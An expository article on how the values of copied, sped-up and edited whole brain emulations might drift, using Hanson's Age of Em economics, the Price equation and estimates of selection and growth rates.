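# Value drift among copied and edited brain emulations

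## Brain emulations and what it means for their values to drift

A whole brain emulation, or em, is software that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and behave as that person would. Many writers call the process "uploading" and the result an "upload". Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. An emulation would start with the original person's memories, skills, temperament and values. A person's values are what they care about for its own sake, as distinct from what they believe, know how to do or plan.

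Several writers doubt that emulations would keep the values of the people whose brains were scanned. Emulations could copy themselves in moments, run much faster than biological brains and be edited, while employers and lenders favored some of them over others. Within a few calendar years, a society of emulations might care about quite different things from the people it was copied from.

### Scan, model, run

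*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the standard route, which is to scan a brain, build a model from the scan, and run the model. The scan would probably destroy the brain. Technicians would fix the tissue chemically, slice it, and image every slice finely enough to show single synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Participants in the 2007 Oxford workshop behind the paper generally agreed that this would take a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometers. Software would then trace each neuron through the images, work out which neurons connect to which, and estimate how each connection behaves. Those estimates would fill in a mathematical model of the cells and synapses. A computer would run the model step by step, with a robotic or simulated body attached so that the mind could perceive and act.

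None of this requires understanding how the whole brain produces thought. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared emulation to porting a program to a new computer, which an engineer can do without knowing how the program works. Whole brain emulation does require what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means there must be a level, somewhere between atoms and whole brain regions, below which the details don't matter. In a computer chip, for example, someone who only needs to follow the ones and zeros can ignore the currents.

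Sandberg and Bostrom also separate an emulation from a mere simulation, and the difference bears directly on values. Treat a brain as a state x that changes by a rule f, given some input I, and produces outputs by a second rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A simulation only has to match the outputs O, while an emulation must also match the rule f, up to a relabeling of the states. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it has none. The rule f also governs how a person's mind changes in response to a bereavement, a promotion or thirty years in one job, so a faithful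 emulation inherits the original's capacity to become someone different.

Even two copies that start in the same state and receive the same treatment may diverge, because brains are noisy and probably chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom still count such copies as emulations, provided each stays within the range expected of the original under the same noise.

The roadmap defines increasing levels of success. A "functional" emulation shows basic brain activity such as sleep and waking, a "species generic" one behaves and learns like a human, and an "individual" one resembles a particular person's brain more than anyone else's. Arguments about value drift assume an individual emulation that can go on learning for years.

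We can ask what a population of emulations would pursue without settling whether they are conscious or whether an upload is the same person as the original, since an emulation that acts on its values will affect the world whether or not it feels anything. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, thinks a good enough upload would probably be conscious, because if neurons were replaced one at a time with exact functional substitutes, there would be no plausible point at which experience would vanish. He is much less sure that the upload would be the same person. Both questions matter to anyone deciding whether to undergo the procedure.

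### What software allows

Once a mind exists as a file and a running program, whoever owns it or controls the hardware can do five things to it that nobody can do to a body.

An operator can copy an emulation. Hanson imagines a machine reading out the state of one emulated brain and writing it into another while the first keeps running. The two minds start out identical, then diverge as their experiences differ. The copy needs no childhood or training. An operator can also speed up an emulation by running it on faster hardware, so that it experiences more subjective time in each calendar day. In Hanson's worked example, an emulation runs about 260 times faster than a human.

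Saving a mind means storing a snapshot from which identical copies can start later. Deletion ends a running copy, though other copies of the same mind or a recent snapshot may survive. Hanson thinks some emulations would see such a deletion as little worse than being too drunk to remember a party, while others would see it as death.

Editing changes the model itself. People already alter their minds with drugs, but they cannot go back and try again. Hanson points out that an experimenter could rerun a crude intervention on an emulation, such as the equivalent of a drug or even torture, any number of times from the same starting point and keep the version that worked. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), an announcement from the San Francisco company Eon Systems, lists being "editable" among the attractions of a future human upload, alongside freedom from illness and death.

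### Two routes by which values drift

Value drift is change over time in the values of a mind or a population, whether or not those affected would have approved of it beforehand. The term is neutral and applies whether a population grows kinder or crueler.

Hanson uses "values" more broadly, for "all preferences, desires, moral convictions, etc." The difference matters if, for example, an emulation stops fearing deletion because it has come to think that its sibling copies carry its life forward. Hanson would call this a change of values because the emulation's preferences have changed. On the narrower definition, it may have changed only a belief and still care about its own survival as much as before.

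A population's values can drift without anyone changing their mind, through selection, in which the mix changes because some types get more copies than others. Suppose there are 100 copies each of two emulated contract lawyers, a trade Hanson also uses as an example. One lawyer will work for almost any pay, and the other insists on free evenings. If the first type doubles in every round of copying and the second stays level, after five rounds there are 3,200 copies of the first and 100 of the second. About 97% of the lawyers then put work ahead of their evenings, up from half.

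Values can also drift within a single emulation. A lawyer who never copies herself might spend thirty subjective years among competitive colleagues and gradually stop caring about the friendships that once mattered most to her. Or an employer might edit out her boredom with routine work, which might also remove her wish for a more varied life.

Evolutionary biologists have exact bookkeeping for this split, in an equation that George Price published in 1970. Give each emulation a score z for how much it values something, and let w be the number of successors it has after one round, counting itself if it carries on. The change in the population's average score is then

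Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

where a bar marks an average, Cov is the covariance and E is the average over the starting population. The first term is selection, and it is nonzero only if the score goes together with the number of copies. The second term is change within lines of descent, the amount by which successors differ from the emulation they came from. Say the hard-working lawyer scores 0.2 on love of leisure and the other scores 0.8, with equal numbers of each. One round of copying takes the average from 0.5 to 0.4, all of it through the first term. If everyone also loses 0.05 through experience at work, the average falls to 0.35, and the extra 0.05 belongs to the second term.

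The two routes depend on each other. Selection can only multiply values that some emulation already holds. Hanson expects selection to settle quickly on the few initial uploads with the most extreme values. Further change would then be limited by how fast individuals' values shift with age or under extreme circumstances.

### Faster by which measure?

The claim is that if emulations can copy themselves freely, the values most of them hold would move further from those of the people first scanned than the values of those people's biological descendants would in the same time. The descendants' values would also drift, since upbringing and culture change human values too. The comparison depends on how time is measured, and there are at least three ways to measure it.

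Drift can be measured per calendar year, per subjective year or per copying generation. Subjective years are counted along a single line of descent, so a thousand copies working side by side for a year add one subjective year to their history, not a thousand. Hanson defines the copying generation as "times copied".

An invented case shows how much these can differ. Suppose a human line and an emulated line undergo the same total shift in values. The human line takes 300 years and twelve generations. The emulated line, running at 260 times human speed, takes 300 subjective years and makes a new copy every three subjective months.

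| Measure | Human line | Emulated line | Rate of drift in the emulated line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 300 | about 1.15 | 260 times faster |
| Subjective years | 300 | 300 | the same |
| Generations | 12 | 1,200 | 100 times slower |

The same history therefore supports both the claim that emulations' values drift at enormous speed and the claim that they are far more stable than ours. The rate per generation is low because a copy starts with all of its parent's values, whereas a human child gets its parents' values only in part. Hanson accordingly says that values pass from parent to child much more reliably among uploads.

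The mechanisms also operate at different rates. Experience accumulates with subjective years. Selection advances with each round of copying, and Hanson expects money and politics to determine how often copying happens, because factories can make new hardware as fast as someone will pay for it. The pace of editing depends on how quickly editors become skilled and when they choose to act. Making every emulation run twice as fast would therefore double the experience accumulated per calendar year, but might have little effect on selection if funding for new hardware is the bottleneck.

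Whether to measure drift in calendar years or subjective years depends on who is asking. A biological human living next to an emulated society would care about calendar years, because they determine how long humans have to react. An emulation wondering whether its successors will share its commitments has more reason to count in subjective years.

### Where the idea came from

Hanson's 1994 essay, first published in the magazine *Extropy*, outlines most of the argument. Hanson argues that human values evolve slowly because a few centuries span only about a dozen generations, and that the world now changes too fast for Darwinian evolution to keep up. He expects cheap copying of emulations to let evolution catch up. The essay assumes that emulations arrive before human-level AI, which later writers have disputed.

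In a 2004 paper, "The Future of Human Evolution", Nick Bostrom argued that competition among uploads could favor minds that had shed the play, art and companionship that people value, and that preventing this might require a single authority able to set rules for the whole world. The workshop for the 2008 roadmap deliberately avoided social and ethical questions, though the roadmap cites Hanson for the view that the economic impact of copyable brains could be immense.

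Carl Shulman's "Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms" (2010) examines how selection would affect groups of emulations. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a set of related emulations whose members will accept deletion for shared aims. Hanson returned to the subject of emulations in 2016 with *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy staffed by them. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes the economist Bryan Caplan as saying that people first react to Hanson's research with "No way! Impossible!" and then think about it for years.

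### The technology in late 2026

Human brain emulation remains a long way off. Zanichelli and colleagues found complete wiring maps, or connectomes, at the level of single synapses only for small animals such as worms and flies. The largest mapped volume of human brain was about one cubic millimeter of cortex, roughly a millionth of the whole, and people had fully checked only 104 of its 16,000 or so neurons. Recording brain activity is even less advanced, and no team had captured more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution. The cost of mapping is falling quickly, from an estimated $16,500 per reconstructed neuron in the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish, largely because AI now does much of the tracing.

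The best-known demonstration came in March 2026, when Eon Systems connected a model of a fruit fly's brain to a simulated body. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a brain model with about 140,000 very simple neurons and some 50 million connections. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory signals such as taste or virtual dust to the brain, reads the activity of a few neurons that normally carry commands to the body, and moves the body accordingly. The simulated fly walks to food, grooms itself and eats. The brain model steers separate controllers that the builders trained to imitate real flies, and these controllers handle the detailed leg movements.

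The result, which Andregg calls "a real uploaded animal", cannot drift through experience. The connections in the model never change with use, so the fly cannot form long-term memories, and Eon Systems lists learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger among the things largely missing. Someone could copy or edit this fly, but it could live for a thousand simulated years and keep the same dispositions.

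Other neuroscientists objected to the word "uploaded". In *The digital sphinx*, a University of Washington team attached the 302-neuron wiring of a worm to a simulated fly body, trained the layers connecting them, and got the hybrid to walk. Lifelike movement is therefore weak evidence that a model reproduces what goes on inside the animal. The paper's published reviews support its warning but find gaps in the experiment. One reviewer wanted the team to scramble the worm's wiring and see whether the fly still walked, and another suspected that the worm's own rhythmic circuits were helping to produce the walking. Eon Systems says its fly does not prove that wiring alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

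Better maps have followed. In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published the wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the counterpart of a spinal cord, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, report that it contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, making it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. They say that modeling the 86 billion neurons of a human brain "remains out of reach". They also describe work on part of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain that combines a wiring map with other data to explain how the circuit learns. That may be the more important advance for the question of values, because the fly model lacks learning.

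Stanford's Digital Brain Project, announced in November 2026, aims to build an AI model of human brain activity, not an emulation. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to train the model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, collected over five years. The scanners measure blood flow and magnetic fields, which are far too coarse to show synapses. Such a model might predict brain activity very well and still be what Sandberg and Bostrom call a simulation.

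Forecasts of when brain emulation will arrive are imprecise. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) gives a median date of 2064, assuming emulation ever arrives, but Sandberg describes the model as largely a combination of his own guesses. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives "likely a few decades".

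## How fast an emulation economy would run compared with human generations

Most of the numbers in arguments about value drift come from one scenario, Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), which derives the wages, speeds and growth of an emulation economy from ordinary economics. Hanson says in an interview with Fitch, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, that he describes a settled society, not the transition to it, and assumes light regulation. Fitch reports that Hanson puts the odds of the whole forecast being right at less than one in a thousand. But each step in the forecast rests on a different assumption, so the steps can be judged separately.

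### Hanson's scenario, step by step

Hanson's scenario starts with emulations that can be copied cheaply. He assumes that running an emulation costs less than hiring a human and that the law allows copying. He also assumes that people can copy emulations, change their speed and make a limited set of tweaks, but can't otherwise redesign them much.

Next, wages fall to subsistence, which for an emulation means the cost of its hardware and energy. Hanson supposes that the emulated contract lawyer will copy herself if the copy could earn enough to find life worth living, even after repaying a loan for its hardware. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers the going rate a little, and she keeps copying until pay reaches her minimum. Other lawyers may refuse to copy themselves at that price, but wages still fall because one willing lawyer's copies can fill the whole profession. The argument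 requires only a few such people in each trade, enough that they can't agree among themselves to keep pay high.

Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans* quotes Hanson as saying that the resulting wage covers the hardware, a share of the training cost, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. The training share soon becomes trivial. If training one lawyer costs $1 million and a million copies go to work, each copy has to recover one dollar.

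Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* predicts that nearly all wages will fall to within a factor of four of hardware costs by the time about 1,000 scanned people are competing, which could still leave wages well above subsistence. In a 2016 review, also titled *The Age of Em*, Peter McCluskey asks whether emulations would earn 50% or 1% more than subsistence, and thinks Hanson hints at 50%. An emulation earning 50% more would have a third of its income left after covering subsistence, while one earning 1% more would have almost nothing to spend on a friendship or hobby that doesn't pay for itself.

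Hanson expects emulations to earn subsistence wages because, if an emulation's pay rises well above the cost of running it, someone can profit by making another copy. This depends mainly on copying staying unrestricted. Trammell and Korinek find that full automation of production could either raise or lower wages, depending on factors including natural resources and the direction of technical change, but Hanson's argument concerns the gap between an emulation's pay and its running cost. Biological humans couldn't live on an emulation's wages, and in Hanson's scenario they retire on their investments.

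Today, adding machines without adding skilled people to run them brings smaller and smaller gains. In *Brain Emulation Economies* (Angle Journal, 2015), Hanson argues that emulations remove this limit because factories can turn out workers as quickly as machines. He puts the doubling time of the world economy at roughly 250,000 years for foragers, 1,000 years for farmers and 15 years for industry, and expects an emulation economy to double in about a month. He bases that figure on the trend across those earlier eras and on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in goods. He assumes that raw materials stay plentiful, so that doubling workers and machines together roughly doubles output.

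Hanson's typical emulation runs at about 1,000 times human speed. In his blog post *Fast Em Bosses*, he argues that the cost of running an emulation should be roughly proportional to its speed, up to perhaps a million times human speed, because brains do many things in parallel and their cells signal far more slowly than electronics. One emulation at 1,000 times human speed therefore needs about as much hardware, and does about as much work, as 1,000 emulations at human speed. This is why Hanson says speed by itself adds little to economic growth.

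Cost does not settle the speed, and the book suggests two other factors, conversation and the length of a career. Emulations running at 1,000 times human speed need to be within 15 kilometers of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Light makes that round trip in a tenth of a millisecond, which feels like a tenth of a second to them. At the same speed, a worker experiences about 83 years in a month, so she can finish a career before the economy doubles and her job changes. The book's chapter *Variations* allows for the estimate being off by a factor of four either way, which gives 250 to 4,000 times human speed.

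Finally, emulated workers would retire. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, Hanson said that after roughly a subjective century an emulation's mind would be too fragile to compete with younger workers. The book allows "a subjective few centuries". Nobody has observed a human mind at age 200, and both figures rest on an analogy with other complex systems, which tend to become inflexible as they adapt to one environment.

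### From calendar years to generations

An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 2.7 subjective years every calendar day and 1,000 every calendar year, or 40 human generations of 25 years each. In the 25 years it takes one human generation to grow up, the emulation would experience 25,000 subjective years, about twice as long as people have farmed.

Hanson expects the emulation era to last only a year or two before something else replaces it. Emulations would experience that as 1,000 to 2,000 years, or 40 to 80 human generations, which is roughly the time from the Middle Ages or ancient Rome to the present.

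If each worker retired after a century, spanning this period would take ten to twenty successive careers. Experience would build up across them only if each new worker were a copy of an experienced one. A worker started from an old saved state would have none of the experience gained since that state was saved.

Emulations have no childhood, so copying generations can be far shorter than 25 years. In *The Age of Em*, most work is done by "spurs", copies that start with the working day and end or retire by the time it finishes. If an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed made one new copy every subjective day, and each copy did the same, there would be 365,000 generations in a calendar year. This figure is a poor measure of drift, however, because most spurs leave no descendants.

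The population's potential growth rate is a better guide. If the number of emulations doubles every month along with the economy, it doubles once every 83 subjective years. That is growth of less than 1% per subjective year, slower than human population growth in the second half of the twentieth century. Selection could go faster only if new copies replaced existing workers instead of adding to them. An employer might replace workers this way, since a replacement needs no training.

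Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), argues that a small chance of conflict between emulations and humans in each emulated generation adds up to a very high chance within one human generation. If the chance is 1% per generation and each generation's risk is independent, the chance of at least one conflict is 55% over the 80 generations in Hanson's two-year era and almost 100% over the 1,000 generations in 25 calendar years. The same calculation applies to any abrupt break in values. However, the result depends heavily on the assumption of independence, and a society that has kept the peace for 50 generations probably has institutions that help it do so.

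### How fast human values already change

Biological evolution is still changing human populations, and geneticists can now measure how fast by using polygenic scores, which add up many small genetic effects to predict a trait. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, computed a score for the amount of schooling people get and compared it with the family histories of 109,120 Icelanders. People with higher scores had fewer children and had them later, so the average score has been falling. Because the score captures only part of the genetic influence on schooling, Kong and colleagues think the full genetic influence could be declining two to three times faster.

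*Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, a British study of 33 polygenic scores in 409,629 people, gives a sense of the size of such changes. Several average scores rose or fell steadily over 30 years of births, by about 5% of a standard deviation. That would be 0.17 standard deviations per century, although emigration or the way people volunteered for the sample could account for some of the change.

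Over longer periods the average pace is slower. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analyzed DNA from 15,836 ancient people. They found shifts of about one standard deviation over 10,000 years, or about 0.01 standard deviations per century, in combinations of genes that now predict complex traits such as body fat and cognitive performance. The gene variants under the strongest selection were unusually likely to affect blood, immunity and inflammation, but the study found no such excess for behavioral or psychiatric traits.

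None of these studies measured values directly. Still, if genes that influence values change at similar rates, natural selection would need roughly 600 to 10,000 years to shift the average person's values by one standard deviation.

Culture changes much faster than genes. In 1958, 4% of Americans told Gallup pollsters that they approved of marriage between Black and white people, and in 2021, 94% did. If attitudes follow a bell curve and people say yes above some fixed point, the average moved by about 3.3 standard deviations in 63 years. Even at the faster British rate, a genetic score would have moved by 0.1, which makes the ratio about 30 to 1. I chose a question on which opinion changed unusually far, and answers to a pollster may shift more easily than what people care about for its own sake, so the ratio for most values is surely smaller. But the difference is too large for these caveats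 to reverse. Ronald Inglehart, the political scientist who founded the World Values Survey, attributed much of the change in rich countries to younger cohorts, raised in greater security, replacing older ones.

Hanson likewise thinks values have shifted over the last few centuries mostly because people got richer and could ignore the social pressures that had made farmers conform.

So comparing emulations with human genetic evolution makes their drift look more exceptional than it is. Human culture is a fairer comparison, and how much faster an emulated culture would move depends on what drives cultural change. If people talking, arguing and growing up drive it, it should keep pace with subjective time, and a culture at 1,000 times human speed could go through those 63 years of American change in 23 days. If economic change drives it, its pace is better measured by how often the economy doubles.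 An economy that doubles monthly instead of every 15 years would then drive cultural change 180 times faster than today's, and one that doubles yearly would drive it 15 times faster.

### Could an economy double every month?

Hanson's own formal model doesn't give a month. In Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the economy's growth rate g is

g = (a + αn + γc) / (1 − β − γ)

where a is the growth rate of general technology, n is the growth rate of the human population, and c is the rate at which computers get cheaper. The weights α, β and γ measure the importance of human labor, of ordinary capital such as buildings, and of computers. Hanson sets a at 1% and n at 1.5%, and has computer prices halve every two years, which makes c about 35%. Before machines can do human jobs, α is 0.25, β is 0.5 and γ is 0.02. The economy then grows by 4.3% a year and doubles in 16 years.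 Once machines can do those jobs, the weight on human labor moves to computers, so α becomes zero and γ becomes 0.27. Growth rises to 45% a year, and the economy doubles in 18 months.

The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the inputs. Making the weights a fifth larger brings it below six months, while reserving some jobs for humans, perhaps because customers prefer human service, lengthens it to 27 months. Falling computer prices matter most. If c is zero, the formula gives growth of about 4.3% even after full automation, because in the model doubling every input less than doubles output. Hanson meant that assumption to be conservative, and the one-month estimate depends on the more generous assumption that returns don't diminish.

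The historical trend is weaker support. The same paper cites Hanson's projection, based on past growth, that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. The projection had large uncertainties, but 2025 has passed without any such change.

*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026) makes a more recent calculation from US government tables that show what each of 398 industries buys from the others. It adds the buildings and equipment each industry requires, replaces human workers with robots and computers, and solves for the fastest rate at which all the industries together could reproduce themselves. After allowances for poorer ores, a costlier energy system and construction delays, such an economy would double in nine months to 1.2 years, depending on how many hours a week the factories run. If people consume part of the output, doubling takes 1.2 to 2.2 years.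 The calculation holds technology fixed apart from automation, so better methods could make growth faster. But the present US economy has too many services and too little heavy industry to grow this fast, and would take several years to reorganize.

Emulations may also need much more computing power than the calculation allows. It assumes that one quadrillion operations per second can match a human brain, though that estimate is uncertain over a ten-thousand-fold range. It prices a data-center server that does 30 quadrillion operations per second at $425,000, including its building and cooling. At those figures, an emulation at human speed would need $14,000 of hardware, and one at 1,000 times human speed would need $14 million. In the discussion under the article, its author accepts that computing costs 1,000 times higher would greatly slow growth. An emulation that tracks every synapse,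 including those irrelevant to its work, could well be that inefficient.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note about robots building robots, also gives an initial doubling time of around a year. It projects that the growth rate will rise as robots get cheaper, doubling after every one to five doublings of the robot population. If the growth rate doubles after every three, the first nine doublings last a little over five years, and the next takes six weeks. A doubling time of a month is therefore not absurd at a later stage, though it's too fast for the beginning. Energy also limits growth. As *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* explains, if a solar panel takes ten days to generate the energy used to make it, an economy powered by such panels can't reproduce itself faster than that payback time allows.

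Caplan thinks the world economy will never double in as little as a year, because there are too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks. The physical calculations show that mines and factories could probably grow that fast, but not whether voters would permit the mines. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* also objects that research productivity is falling sharply, which weakens forecasts that rely on new ideas speeding up the discovery of more ideas. This affects Hanson's argument less, since much of the growth he predicts comes from making more workers and machines of existing kinds.

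Given all this, a year seems to me a more defensible starting point than a month.

### What changes if the economy doubles yearly

An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed experiences 1,000 subjective years per calendar year, however fast or slowly the economy grows. Wages also stay at subsistence when growth is slower, as long as people can copy emulations freely, because making another copy is still profitable whenever pay exceeds costs.

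Slower economic growth reduces how fast the population can expand, from twelve doublings a year to one, and any selection that works by adding copies slows by the same factor. Slower growth also removes one of Hanson's two reasons for choosing 1,000 times human speed, because 83 times human speed is enough for a worker to finish a career before the economy doubles.

The effect on total drift is less clear, because slower growth may make the whole era last longer. In his post *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson suggests that an emulation economy might double about twenty times before other forms of AI overtake it. The table applies that figure to four cases.

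| Case | Doubling time | Speed (human = 1) | Length of era | Subjective years in the era |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's estimate | 1 month | 1,000 | 20 months | about 1,700 |
| Slower growth, same speed | 1 year | 1,000 | 20 years | 20,000 |
| Slower growth, speed matched to careers | 1 year | 83 | 20 years | about 1,700 |
| Slower growth, human speed | 1 year | 1 | 20 years | 20 |

Biological humans would have more time to react in all three slower cases. But in the second, the emulations go through twelve times as much history before the era ends, so a slower economy could produce more drift in total.

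The last row is a real possibility, at least early on. *Variations* says that the first emulations would run near human speed, and predicts that typical speeds would decline slowly later, as cities grow and signals take longer to cross them. *Fast Em Bosses* adds that emulations who often talk to humans would stay near human speed, and that those who manage physical systems would run at speeds suited to them. For example, an emulation operating a full-sized crane would gain little from running so fast that each swing felt like an hour. If most emulations ran at such speeds, experience would change their values about as fast as it changes ours, and only copying and editing could make their values drift much faster.

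The weakest assumption in *The Age of Em* is that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations appear. Hanson told Jim Rutt that he had asked AI researchers how far their own subfields had come in 20 years. The median answer was 5 to 10% of the way to human abilities, which implies two to four centuries in all. In 2016 McCluskey already considered this assumption one of the most doubtful, and progress in AI since then has made it very hard to defend.

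Rutt argued that if AI came first, there would be little point in making emulations. Hanson replied that if emulations remained the best choice for a substantial share of jobs, his analysis would still apply to those jobs. If they were best at none, the economy might grow just as fast, but nobody would lend an emulation money for new copies in the hope of being repaid from its wages. People might still upload themselves to avoid dying, and run as fast as their savings allowed. The thousand subjective years could then still pass in one calendar year, but demand for workers would no longer determine who got copied.

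## Selection: who gets copied, and what that does to the mix of values

Selection can change a population's values without anyone intending it. An employer who copies contract lawyers for their speed, without asking what they value, will still shift the mix of values if fast lawyers tend to care about different things from slow ones.

The first term of the Price equation, Cov(w, z)/w̄, represents the effect of selection, which depends on how closely a value z is associated with the number of successors w. *Price's equation made clear* treats the second term as covering everything other than selection, which for emulations includes any change that experience or an editor makes to a mind.

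The covariance is the same whether a value makes an emulation productive or merely accompanies a trait that does. If the best programmers happened to love chess, a society of their copies would love chess too, even if chess didn't help them program.

### Choosing whom to scan

The first round of selection happens before any emulation starts work. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports that Hanson expects only a few hundred people, perhaps as many as a thousand, to be scanned, mostly from among the most productive on the planet. Hanson compares typical emulations to today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medalists.

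Suppose, for illustration, that productivity follows a bell curve and employers scan the 300 most productive of 8 billion people. The cutoff is then about 5.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the people above it average about 5.5. If some value has a correlation of 0.2 with productivity, those 300 people will average 0.2 × 5.5 = 1.1 standard deviations above everyone else on that value. A correlation of 0.2 is realistic for some traits. The psychologists Murray Barrick and Michael Mount found roughly that correlation between conscientiousness and job performance in 1991.

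A shift of 1.1 standard deviations puts the average scanned person above about 86% of people. Natural selection would need about 650 years to move a population that far at the fastest steady rate in the British study of polygenic scores. The 300 scanned people would still differ from one another almost as much as people in general do, and about one in eight would score below the human average.

Scanning 1,000 people instead of 300 lowers the average shift only from 1.1 to 1.07. The correlation matters far more, since a correlation of 0.05 gives a shift of less than 0.3. The calculation also assumes that the bell curve holds at extremes where nobody can check it, and that employers can identify the 300 best workers. In practice they would pick people with impressive careers, which also depend on luck and family money.

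Employers would also need volunteers. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson notes that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment as emulations or be killed against their will. Willing candidates would therefore be unusual in how they think about death, copies and the future. Because these attitudes directly determine who takes part, this selection could shift some values much more than a weak link between values and productivity would.

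### Copying in rounds

Once emulations are at work, selection continues with every round of copying. The replicator equation describes how the share p of one type changes:

dp/dt = p(f − f̄)

Here f is the type's growth rate and f̄ is the average for the whole population. A type gains share whenever it grows faster than average, even if every type is growing. *The Price Equation Program* shows that this is again the selection term of the Price equation, with members of the type scored 1 and everyone else 0.

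Suppose one emulation in 1,000 is willing to work without days off, and this type's growth rate is 10 percentage points per round higher than everyone else's. The others outnumber it 999 to 1 at first, and that ratio shrinks by a factor of e^0.1 each round, so the type reaches half the population after ln(999)/0.1, or about 69 rounds. If growth compounds once per round instead of continuously, it takes about 72.

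| Starting share | Advantage per round | Rounds to reach half | Time at one week per round | Time at 25 years per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 69 | 16 months | over 1,700 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 10% | 207 | 4 years | about 5,200 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 691 | 13 years | about 17,000 years |

Starting out rare is only a small obstacle. A type takes three times as long to reach half the population if it starts out a million times rarer, but ten times as long if its advantage is a tenth as large.

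Weekly rounds are easier to sustain in a fast-growing economy. If the economy doubles every month, there is enough new hardware for the favored type to keep its 10% weekly advantage without anyone shutting down a rival. If the economy doubles once a year, there is enough new hardware only until the type makes up about 13% of the population. After that, employers would have to replace existing workers to maintain the 10% advantage.

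Lenders who can identify the winning type in advance could shorten the process, because they wouldn't need to wait 69 rounds for it to spread. Hanson expects investors to look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", since such people would be the most likely to repay a loan for new copies.

### Why copies inherit more than children do

Animal breeders use the rule R = h²S. S is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average on some trait, R is how far their offspring exceed it, and h² is heritability, the share of the variation that parents reliably pass on through their genes. If the parents are one standard deviation above average and heritability is 0.35, the offspring will average 0.35 standard deviations above. They don't inherit the rest because much of what made the parents stand out came from upbringing, experience or luck.

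Copying an emulation loses none of this. A lawyer who taught herself over ten years to stop minding weekend work can't pass that on to a child through her genes, but her copy has it from the first moment. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* notes that the Price equation applies to learning and culture as well as genetics, so no new theory is needed, but selection has more traits to act on. Employers could even choose which moment of a person's life to copy, for example by copying the lawyer from her most diligent month and never from after her divorce. They could also train many copies and keep the best.

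### Where selection runs out

Selection works only when emulations differ, and over time it removes those differences. Exact copies have the same values, so the covariance between their values and their number of successors is zero. In the example above, the type without days off gains 2.5 percentage points per round when it makes up half the population, but only 0.01 points once it reaches 99.9%.

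Selection alone therefore cannot move the population's average on a value beyond the most extreme person originally scanned. Among 300 people who average 1.1 standard deviations above the human average on some value, the highest would probably be at about 3.9. If that person's copies replaced everyone else's, the population average would rise from 1.1 to 3.9 and then stop. It would probably stop sooner, because the most extreme person on one value is unlikely to also be the best worker.

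Selection would continue only if new differences kept appearing. Employers could add some by scanning more people. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argues that software checks could practically eliminate copying errors, but that new variants would still arise as individuals learn, mature, acquire new abilities or share mental modules. Preventing all of that might require what he calls a "fossilized world", with no personal experiments and no social change. Hanson expects an emulation with a million siblings to try harder to differ from them, including in its values.

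Bostrom adds that stopping new variants would not be enough. Some people alive today would happily make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, so selection could favor them from the start.

### Would employers choose docile workaholics?

Hanson predicts that emulations will tend to be smart, conscientious, agreeable and religious, and will work perhaps 12 hours per subjective day. He expects them to still marry, make friends and care about their status. Caplan thinks this picture is much too human. In his critique on Econlib, he asks why employers wouldn't mostly copy "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who serve without complaint.

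Caplan argues in a later Econlib post (2016) that most people would not see emulations as human, so the law would not protect them. The humans who choose which brains to copy could then select for docile personalities. As the economy grew, treating emulations well would cost more and more, so nothing would reverse that first choice. He adds in another Econlib post (2016) that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend resources frightening them into obedience. He concludes that a large majority of emulations would effectively be slaves "with little human personality".

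Hanson agrees with Caplan that competition would select the most productive workers. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he argues that the most productive people known today are therefore the best evidence of what emulations would be like. He says those he knows are nothing like robots, and asks Caplan to name any who are. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em*, he accepts that emulations might be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than people are now. But he notes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and that we can still understand them by analogy with ourselves.

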